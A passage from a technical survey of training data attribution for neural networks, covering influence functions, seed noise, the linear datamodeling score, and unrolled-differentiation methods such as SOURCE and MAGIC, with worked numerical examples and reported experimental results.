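The 2022 experiments used small networks, but later papers still use their account of the formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied the damped Gauss–Newton score to language models a year later, and *Steering by Influence* still justifies its scores through the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical answer to the formula's unrealistic assumptions. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, concludes more generally that one has to say what a score approximates before asking how accurate it is. Later work has also reported higher correlations with retraining. With more accurate inverses, Wang and colleagues reached rank correlations of around 0.5 in many settings, though they measured these on random training subsets instead of single deletions.

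### Shifting a whole distribution of models

The PBRF stays close to one trained network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a different justification, which concerns all the networks that training might produce. It models the trained weights as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution with density proportional to $e^{-\beta\mathcal L(\theta)}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the average training loss and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima of the loss.

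Reducing an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the loss from $\mathcal L$ to $\mathcal L - \varepsilon\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and so changes the distribution of trained models. The theorem is about which small shift $\theta \mapsto \theta + \varepsilon r(\theta)$ best turns the old distribution into the new one. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and new distributions, divided by $\beta$, as the temperature goes to zero. For small enough $\varepsilon$, no smooth and bounded $r$ does better than one that equals the influence function $H^+\nabla\ell$ on the global minima, where $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian.

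The reason is simple at low temperature. The scaled divergence reduces to the average amount by which the shifted models' new training loss exceeds its minimum. To second order in $\varepsilon$, the part that depends on the shift is

$$\varepsilon^2\Big(\tfrac12\, r^\top H r - r^\top\nabla\ell\Big),$$

which is smallest when $Hr = \nabla\ell$. Moving along a flat valley adds nothing at this order. The result therefore says that shifted models land near the new minima, but not how the retrained models spread out along a valley.

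The theorem does not need convexity, but it does need the first three derivatives of each example's loss to be bounded, the average loss to reach its minimum, and the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at the global minima to stay above a positive constant. It also has a technical condition that certain integrals be finite. With cross-entropy and no penalty on the weights, the average loss may have no minimum, because if a network can classify every training example correctly, the loss may keep falling as the weights grow.

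The most restrictive condition is that each example's loss be the same at every global minimum. The two-minimum example with $m = 0$ violates it, since an observation of +1 has loss −1 at $\theta = 1$ and +1 at $\theta = -1$. Any extra weight on that observation leaves the only global minimum on the positive side, and no small shift can move models there from the negative side. A network that fits every example exactly under squared error satisfies the condition because every loss is zero at every global minimum. But it has the same interpolation collapse as least squares, so the best small shift is zero.

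The theorem does not show whether $1/n$, the step that corresponds to a deletion, is small enough. The Boltzmann distribution is also only a model of training. It is the limiting distribution of gradient descent with a certain kind of added noise, which resembles but differs from ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a second theorem that does not assume this distribution and concerns differentiating through the training run.

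### A covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

At a positive temperature, the derivative needs no Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give each example a weight $w_i$ and consider the distribution of weights $\theta$ with density proportional to $\exp\big(-\sum_i w_i L(z_i,\theta)\big)$ times a prior. Differentiating the expected loss on a query gives

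$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb E\big[L(q,\theta)\big] = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big).$$

An example is helpful if its loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary. Under mild conditions, the identity also holds for singular models. If the distribution over weights is narrow and the Hessian is invertible, the covariance of the two losses is approximately $S/n$, which is the usual prediction for the effect of deleting the example.

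The covariance is still a derivative. For the mean of 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 with a flat prior, the covariance between the losses on 9 and on the query 8 is 2.42. The influence formula gives 2.4, but deleting the 9 raises the expected loss by 3.53. The covariance includes higher-order features of the loss, but it does not correct for the size of the step that deletion takes.

The covariance can reflect a second minimum, though. In the two-minimum example with a large sample whose sum is zero, the distribution covers both minima equally. Adding a +1 to the sample moves the expected $\theta$ from 0 to about 0.76. The covariance predicts a movement of 1, while the influence formula at either minimum predicts only $1/(8n)$.

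Sampling all the minima of a deep network is not feasible, so Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a penalty, $\tfrac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$, that pulls samples towards the trained weights $\theta^s$. To leading order, this local version gives the damped influence score, with damping $\gamma$. The penalty also removes most of the information about distant minima. In the two-minimum example, $\gamma = 10$ leaves the other minimum with about two billionths of the probability. Their experiments used values of $\gamma$ between 300 and 50,000, though the effect of a given value depends on the network.

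To estimate the covariance, they take noisy gradient steps around the trained weights and record the losses on the training examples and queries at each step. They tested the method on a ResNet-9 image classifier with about two million parameters, using the linear datamodeling score. For each setting, they retrained the network on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment five times. The local covariance matched EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the inverse Hessian, and both scored higher than TRAK and the plain product of gradients. The covariance did slightly better on small training sets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster.

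Two details limit what we can conclude about retraining from these scores. The scored network trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained networks trained for only one. The formula in the paper's appendix also ranks queries within each retrained network, whereas the usual score ranks retrained networks for each query, so the scores may not be comparable with those in other work.

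The method did worse on a language model, Pythia-14M (14 million parameters), which Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on subsets of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. The local covariance scored 0.110 after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain product of gradients, which uses no curvature. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. For the largest models they tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, computing the covariance was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but they did not check those scores by retraining. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since built on the same covariance.

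In the image experiments, the scores of the covariance, EK-FAC and the plain gradient product varied substantially between random seeds, and they rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodeling score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual examples.

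## Random variation between training runs

The convergence proof for M-estimators requires the data alone to determine the estimate. Neural network training breaks this condition, because the final weights also depend on the training seed, which determines the random initial weights and the order of the batches.

Write $f(D,\xi)$ for the query's loss after training on the data set $D$ with seed $\xi$, and $F(D)$ for the average of this loss over all seeds. A single run gives $f(D,\xi) = F(D) + e$, where $e$ is noise with mean zero. If $D$ has $n$ examples and the run with the extra example $z$ has its own seed and noise $e'$, the sensitivity curve is

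$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(z) = (n+1)\big[F(D\cup\{z\}) - F(D)\big] + (n+1)(e'-e).$$

The average effect of one example typically shrinks like $1/n$, so the first term can converge as the training set grows. The second term has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,(n+1)\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the query's loss across seeds. If $\sigma$ stays constant, this noise grows in proportion to $n$. It would grow even if $\sigma$ shrank like $1/\sqrt n$, and it vanishes only if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/n$. The median's sensitivity curve also stays random in large samples, but its spread approaches a fixed size.

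Suppose the training set has 100,000 examples, adding one more changes the average loss by 0.00001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. The example's effect then contributes 1 to the sensitivity curve, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 7,000.

### How many runs a single example takes

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise. If one trains $R$ networks with the example and $R$ without it, all with independent seeds, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. This equals the true effect $\delta$ when

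$$R = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this comes to $0.005/10^{-10}$, or 50 million runs in each arm. Even then, the estimated effect has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Since $\delta$ is about $S/n$, where $S$ is the size of the influence score, the number of runs is about $2\sigma^2n^2/S^2$. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs, and each run also takes longer.

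The effect of removing a group of examples is much easier to measure than the effect of removing one. If removing each of 1,000 examples changes the loss by 0.00001 in the same direction, and the effects add up, removing all of them changes it by 0.01. Training 50 runs per arm is enough to reduce the standard error to 0.01. If the effects have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.0003. Reducing the standard error to that level takes 50,000 runs per arm.

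### Sharing seeds between the two arms

An experimenter can also train both networks of a pair with the same seed, in the hope that the noise cancels. If the two losses have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of their difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of runs per arm falls to

$$R = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

In the example above, a correlation of 0.99 reduces the number of runs needed from 50 million to 500,000. For a single pair to be enough, $1-\rho$ would have to be as small as 0.00000002. Pairing leaves the average difference unchanged, so it estimates the same effect with less noise.

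Even when two runs share a seed, deleting an example from one can shift every later example into a different batch. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) avoid this in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* by giving the example zero weight in the loss instead of deleting it. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training image, they trained ten times with it and ten times without, kept the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero.

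When each of the ten runs started from different initial weights, the average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. The averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487 when all runs started from the same initial weights and only the batch order varied. Most of the noise on the digits therefore came from the initial weights.

These p-values are more useful for comparison than as absolute measures. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an image shared their initial weights, while the variance used in the test also includes pairs of runs with different initial weights.

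Larger models did worse in the same test. With fixed initial weights, the average p-value on the digits was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the increase to model complexity, but a p-value depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise, so it also rises if single images matter less to the larger model.

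### When paired runs drift apart

Even with the same seed, two runs can end far apart after a tiny difference early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with the same batches and other random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different minima. The evidence was that the training loss rose partway along the straight line between the two networks' final weights. Later in training, the same change did not have this effect.

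Training usually passes through the whole data set many times, so an added example first changes the weights during the first pass, when training is most sensitive. This timing is unfavourable for attribution. An added example changes the weights in a similar way to one of the perturbations that Kwok and colleagues tested, which imitates an extra gradient step on a random batch but with a rescaled size.

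Different minima can still give the same predictions. But being in the same valley of the loss is not enough for attribution, because two networks there could have losses on a query that differ by 0.001, a hundred times the effect in the example above. The paired sensitivity curve stays bounded only if this difference shrinks like $1/n$.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so pairing should help more in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. However, more pretraining made some language models less stable. Wider or shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate also improved stability but did not eliminate the early divergence. Hardware also adds noise that a shared seed does not remove, because a GPU does not always return exactly the same result for the same computation.

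### Influence on a distribution of models

Averaging over seeds treats the variation between runs as noise, but an example can also affect how much the runs vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference between two distributions. Let $X$ be the measurement on a model trained with the example and $Y$ the measurement on a model trained without it, both random because of the seed. They propose three ways to compare the two:

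- Mean influence is $\mathbb E(X) - \mathbb E(Y)$.
- Variance influence is $\operatorname{Var}(Y) - \operatorname{Var}(X)$, the increase in variance when the example is removed.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance $\mathcal W_2$ between the two distributions. For a single number, one can estimate it by sorting equally many values of $X$ and $Y$, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

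For two normal distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a query's loss has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 across seeds. Removing example A raises the mean to 1.05 and doesn't change the standard deviation, while removing example B raises the mean to only 1.01 but the standard deviation to 0.3. A has the larger mean influence (0.05 in magnitude, compared with 0.01), but B has the larger Wasserstein influence (0.20, compared with 0.05).

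The same thing happened when Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to points on a line in a small regression task. Removing one training point changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, so the neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence.

They also removed a random tenth of the training data 20 times and ranked the removals by each measure, using a data set about concrete strength and one of handwritten digits. The top two removals by mean influence and by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on the digits. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about the 10% expected from two random rankings. Some of this disagreement may come from estimation error, because they trained 50 models per removal, and a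 variance estimated from 50 values is typically off by about 20%.

### Noisy or broken

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the distributional view to reinterpret earlier reports that attribution methods fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", because if changing the seed affects a model's output far more than removing the example does, even a perfect prediction of the average effect will hardly correlate with the result of one retraining.

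To test this, they trained a network with three hidden layers on the concrete data, then retrained it with one example left out at a time. They predicted the retrained networks' outputs with unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final weights through every training step. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they averaged both over seeds, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with several hundred. The full-data and retrained models had independent seeds, so the result does not depend on pairing runs by seed.

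The experiment shows that deleting a single training example has a measurable average effect on this network and that a derivative can predict that effect. It doesn't test the influence formula, which uses only the final weights. If $\sigma$ and $S$ stayed the same, the number of seeds needed would grow with the square of the training set's size, so a set a thousand times larger would need hundreds of millions of seeds instead of hundreds.

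Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between average attribution scores and average leave-one-out effects for any of the attribution methods they tested. They averaged over ten runs and five checkpoints per run, which may have been too few to reveal a correlation. They recommend relying on attribution only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect clearly exceeds the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

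### Influence as a hypothesis test

Another way to account for the seed is to ask how easily one can tell from a trained model's output whether a subset $\mathcal S$ of the data was in the training set. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of $\mathcal S$ by how easily one can reject the null hypothesis that training used the full data set, in favor of the alternative that it left out $\mathcal S$.

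Their argument against ranking examples by their mean effect uses two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten on average, so the mean effects are equal. A developer who retrains once should remove the first example, because removing the second will probably change nothing. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the best should remove the second, since there is a 65% chance that at least one run will show the larger gain.

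A full description of the test is a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed removals for each rate of false alarms. Two such curves can cross, and then neither example is more influential at every rate of false alarms. To get a single number, Panda and colleagues compare the curve with that of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and $\mu$. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the rate of missed removals, then

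$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They call $\mu$ the Gaussian influence.

When the seed noise is normal and removal only shifts the mean, $\mu$ is $\delta/\sigma$, the effect divided by the noise. In the earlier example, $\delta = 0.00001$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, so $\mu = 0.0002$. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal in 5.002% of cases, almost no better than guessing. The earlier number of runs per arm equals $2/\mu^2$, or 50 million.

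Panda and colleagues justify the normal form with a theorem from differential privacy, a field that limits what a computation's output can reveal about any one person's data. Training consists of many small steps, and combining many weak tests gives a trade-off curve close to the normal one, much as sums of many small random terms are close to normal. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on how easily one can tell the two cases apart. It does not show that the final models' losses follow the normal form, and they do not follow it for an example that matters in only one run out of ten.

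Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without each subset. The f-INE algorithm instead uses a single training run and substitutes variation between points in that run for variation between runs. At many points during training, it measures how well the query's gradient aligns with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes $\mathcal S$ and one that excludes it. It then computes $\mu$ from the two sets of measurements.

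The resulting scores are more consistent across seeds. On handwritten digits, Panda and colleagues found that f-INE selected far more consistent sets of examples across runs than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients over checkpoints. They measured consistency by dividing the number of examples that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on instructions to which they had added 100 with a negative slant, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Over three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less relative to their mean than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS.

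Finding planted examples is useful evidence, but consistency across training runs is not enough on its own, because a score that ignored the model entirely would be perfectly consistent. Nguyen and colleagues had already warned against methods that are more stable than the effect they estimate. In their tests on the digits, the cosine between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect. Panda and colleagues did not compare f-INE's scores with retraining, so those scores could also be more stable than the effect they estimate.

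### The linear datamodeling score

Because single deletions have such small effects, researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many examples at once. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with TRAK. It uses $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each. For each subset and query $q$, the attribution method predicts an output $G_q(S_m)$, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. Retraining on the subset gives the true value $F_q(S_m)$, the model's output averaged over seeds. The score is the rank correlation between the two across subsets, averaged over $Q$ queries:

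$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{Spearman}_{m}\big(G_q(S_m),\,F_q(S_m)\big).$$

Since $F_q$ is an average over seeds, Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the LDS as a test of mean influence. They recommend a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which would also measure how well a method predicts changes in the spread across seeds.

In practice, researchers replace $F_q(S_m)$ with the average over a few runs, often five, and the remaining noise lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the true average output across subsets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between seeds on the same subset, and $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ the noise-to-signal ratio. Averaging $R$ independent seeds gives an output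 with variance $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise is independent of the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations then gives

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

In 1904, Charles Spearman described how measurement error weakens correlations in this way. The formula holds for ordinary (Pearson) correlation rather than rank correlation, but the two differed by at most about 0.02 in Vary and colleagues' tests.

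They estimated $\lambda$ from large collections of retrained models. For the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they trained 40 networks on each of 300 subsets. For the language models BERT on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2, they trained 20 networks on each of 400 subsets. The median ratios over queries imply the following shares of the true correlation:

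| Data | Noise-to-signal ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, even a method that predicted every average output exactly would have a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{4.43} = 0.48$ with one seed and $1/\sqrt{1.686} = 0.77$ with five. Using more subsets would not raise these values. Random variation between training runs lowers the scores of all methods tested on the same retrained models about equally, so it rarely changes which one scores best, but it makes scores from different data sets or numbers of seeds hard to compare.

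The image classifier started from random weights, while both language models were pretrained. The lower ratios for the language models fit the finding that pretrained networks are more stable, though the tasks and architectures differ too. The WikiText-2 figure also leaves out part of the seed noise. Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every subset there and removed the part of each seed's effect common to all subsets, because that part cancels in the correlation.

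### Correcting the score for noise

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. The variance between runs on the same subset estimates the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the observed variance of the $R$-run averages estimates the signal variance $\sigma_F^2$. For example, if the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3.43, the average of two runs has variance 2.715. Subtracting $3.43/2 = 1.715$ recovers the signal variance of 1, and multiplying the observed correlation by $\sqrt{2.715} = 1.65$ recovers the true correlation.

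The correction also changes how best to use a fixed number of retrainings $N$. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces the loss of correlation but leaves fewer subsets, and Vary and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many retrainings instead of 1,000 times. In their experiments, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score at the same accuracy with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings.

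Using few subsets lowers the score further, because rank correlation is biased towards zero in small samples. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal and the true rank correlation is 0.40, the estimate from ten subsets averages about 0.37. Averaging over thousands of queries does not remove the bias, because it has the same direction for most of them. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with a standard correction for this bias gave the same accuracy as 96 without it.

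### From half the data to one example

All three noise-to-signal ratios come from removing a random half of the training data, so they do not measure the noise in removing one example. Assuming that the effects of single examples add up gives a rough conversion. The variance of the output across random halves of $n$ examples is then about $n/4$ times the variance $s^2$ of the single-example effects. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the signal variance in the LDS is about 12,500 times $s^2$.

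Under the same assumption, the noise variance is about 43,000 times $s^2$ ($3.43 \times 12{,}500$). Reducing the standard error of a leave-one-out effect to $s$ would take about 86,000 runs per arm with independent seeds. The number for QNLI, which also has 50,000 training examples in these experiments, is about 4,750 runs per arm, even though a single seed there preserves 92% of the correlation in the LDS.

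## Unfinished training and derivatives through the training run

The convergence proof requires the trained weights to depend only on the data and to be at a minimum of the training loss. Fixing the seed meets the first requirement but not the second. Developers usually stop training before the exact minimum because it is hard to reach and reaching it can cause overfitting.

When training stops early, the influence formula still estimates how far the minimum would move if the example's weight in the loss changed, but it uses the gradient and Hessian at the stopped parameters. The stopped parameters would move by a different amount. In a direction with curvature $c$, the inverse Hessian contributes the factor $1/c$, which is the response after unlimited training. Training is slow where the loss curves gently, so after a limited number of steps the parameters have hardly responded in those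 directions, yet the formula predicts its largest movements there. Damping reduces these predictions, but the score then approximates the proximal response rather than the response at the end of the actual run.

The learning rate and the order of the examples also affect the result of a run that stops early, because each later step partly overwrites the effect of earlier ones. The influence formula includes neither.

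### Differentiating one step at a time

The alternative is to treat the final weights as a function of $w$, the weight of the example $z$, where $w = 1$ is ordinary training and $w = 0$ is removal. If the initial weights and the batches are fixed, this function is deterministic, and one can differentiate it through every training step.

Stochastic gradient descent moves the weights at step $t$ by the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the average gradient of a batch of $B$ examples. Let $r_t = d\theta_t/dw$ be the response of the weights at that step. It starts at zero, and the chain rule gives

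$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t \;-\; \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The first term carries the earlier response forward, and the second adds the push that $z$ gives at this step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compute the response this way during training, without storing earlier weights.

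Take a single parameter that starts at 0, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, a learning rate of 0.5, and the training values 9 and 3 in batches of one. The Hessian is 1, so each step halves the existing response. If the 9 comes first, the two steps are:

- The gradient of the 9 is 0 − 9 = −9. The parameter moves to 4.5, and the response to the weight of the 9 becomes 4.5.
- The gradient of the 3 is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. The parameter moves to 3.75, and the response halves to 2.25.

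In the opposite order, the parameter goes to 1.5 and then to 5.25, and the response is 3.75. Training without the 9 ends at 1.5 in both orders, so both derivatives exactly predict the effect of removing it.

The influence formula wrongly predicts a larger effect when the 9 came first. At the stopped weights, it predicts that removing the 9 lowers the parameter by 2.63 in that case and by 1.88 when the 9 came last. A model that has just trained on the 9 fits it better, so its gradient on the 9 is smaller, even though the 9's effect on the final parameter is larger. With a learning rate of 0.1, the true effects are 0.81 and 0.87, so the order matters much less. But the formula predicts about 3.9 in both cases, because two small steps cover little of the distance to the minimum at 6.

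The recursion assumes that later batches stay the same. Rege points out that in reinforcement learning, where a model generates some of its own later training data, this assumption leaves out part of an example's effect.

### When the response converges to the influence function

In a direction with constant curvature $c$, where $z$ has a constant gradient $g$, full-batch training gives a response after $K$ steps of

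$$r_K = -\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^K}{c}\cdot\frac{g}{n}.$$

For a small enough learning rate, the power goes to zero as training continues, and $n\,r_K$ approaches the influence function, $-g/c$. Where the curvature is zero, old contributions do not shrink, so they remain in the response in full.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this result for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses. If the weights converge to the set of local minima, then with probability 1 the scaled response $n\,r_t$ approaches the set of vectors of the form

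$$-H^{+}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*) + v, \qquad Hv = 0,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a local minimum, $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian there, and $v$ points along flat directions. The theorem says nothing about the size of $v$, which depends on the path of training and need not settle. In generalised linear models $v$ is zero, so the response converges to the influence function itself.

The proof compares the recursion with a differential equation that describes training with infinitely small steps. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, fast enough for the noise from random batches to vanish but slowly enough that the weights can still move any distance. A rate proportional to $1/t$ satisfies both requirements, unlike a constant rate. The weights and the response must also stay bounded. The gradient of $z$ and the average Hessian must be bounded and change at a limited rate, and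 a ReLU network can violate this condition at its kinks.

Other conditions concern the minima. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian must stay above a positive constant. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started near a minimum, must converge fast enough that the remaining distance, added up over time, is finite. The gradient of $z$ must also have no component along a flat direction, because nothing would oppose that component and the response would grow without bound. When flat directions come from symmetries, as in the product network, the gradient has no component along them. If training ends at a saddle point instead of a minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

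These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but the theorem's conclusion is narrower than that of the convergence result for sensitivity curves. It shows that two derivatives, one given by the influence formula and the other by unrolled differentiation, approach each other as the number of training steps goes to infinity with the training set fixed. The theorem therefore supports using the influence formula in place of unrolled differentiation late in training, but it does not show whether either predicts the effect of removing training data.

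Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on their concrete-strength dataset, UCI Concrete. Throughout training, they correlated the output changes predicted by unrolled differentiation with those predicted by influence functions. The correlation reached about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates, as the theory suggests. The gradient of the measurement had only a tiny component in flat directions, so the unknown $v$ hardly affected the predictions.

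### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Differentiating through every step is expensive, and by 2024 the largest network to which anyone had applied it exactly had about 300,000 parameters. That figure comes from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, who introduced a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, average Hessian and learning rate as constant within each. The steps of a segment then add up to a closed formula. In a direction with curvature $c$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies the example's gradient by

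$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kc}}{c},$$

and every later segment shrinks the result by a factor $e^{-\eta Kc}$, with that segment's own values. The table shows these factors for a learning rate of 0.1 and segments of 100 steps.

| Curvature | Inverse Hessian | SOURCE, one segment | Damped inverse, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Share left after another segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 0.37 |
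| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 0.90 |

With one segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$. Researchers had chosen the damping for numerical convenience, but here it depends on the training run, and a short run or a low learning rate calls for strong damping. The last column shows that later training erases the effect of early examples in directions where the loss curves sharply, but preserves most of it where the loss is nearly flat.

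SOURCE multiplies the compute needed for influence functions by the number of checkpoints it uses, and the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments of training. Bae and colleagues tested it by retraining models of up to 120 million parameters on random halves of the data. When each method used one trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task. When scores were averaged over ten trained models, it still scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. All methods' correlations dropped sharply when only a single example was removed.

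In the clearest test of unfinished training, Bae and colleagues stopped networks after three passes through partly corrupted data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE did best. It also did well at estimating how the first stage of training affected the final model when a second stage used different data. The influence formula cannot separate the two stages and relies on the assumption that the final weights are optimal for both data sets.

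Some of SOURCE's error comes from its reliance on EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues' more accurate inverse also works with SOURCE. It raised the LDS of influence functions, averaged over several trained models, from 0.25 to 0.6 on a convolutional network.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative without these approximations. It starts from the query's gradient at the final weights and works backwards through the recorded run. At each step, it adds up each batch example's contribution, then converts the gradient with respect to the weights after the step into one with respect to the weights before it. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every training example, but only for one query. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

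The MAGIC paper calls the problem single-model attribution because it concerns how one particular model would have turned out on different data. In the paper's tests, each retrained model had the same initial weights and data order as the original, so seed noise did not limit the score. When random sets of 1% of the training data were removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

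The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC, because MAGIC differentiates through training on the same sequence of batches that the test repeats, while TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions estimate effects that need not depend on one exact sequence. But MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. To predict the average effect over seeds, one can average MAGIC's derivatives over several runs, each of which requires a full training run and a backward pass.

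*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each original model. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a GPT-2-style model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, it scored above 0.99 in both cases.

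They also developed two successors that need fewer backward passes than there are queries. Both use the fact that one pass can return the derivative of any weighted sum of the queries' losses. MAGE chooses the sums that best reconstruct the full table of influences, and SPELL chooses sums that give every query equal importance. With 100 passes for the 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. MAGE reconstructed the CIFAR-10 table with a relative error of 0.16, yet its LDS was 0.34, because a few queries with large influences dominate the reconstruction error while the LDS counts all queries equally.

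### Is the output linear in an example's weight?

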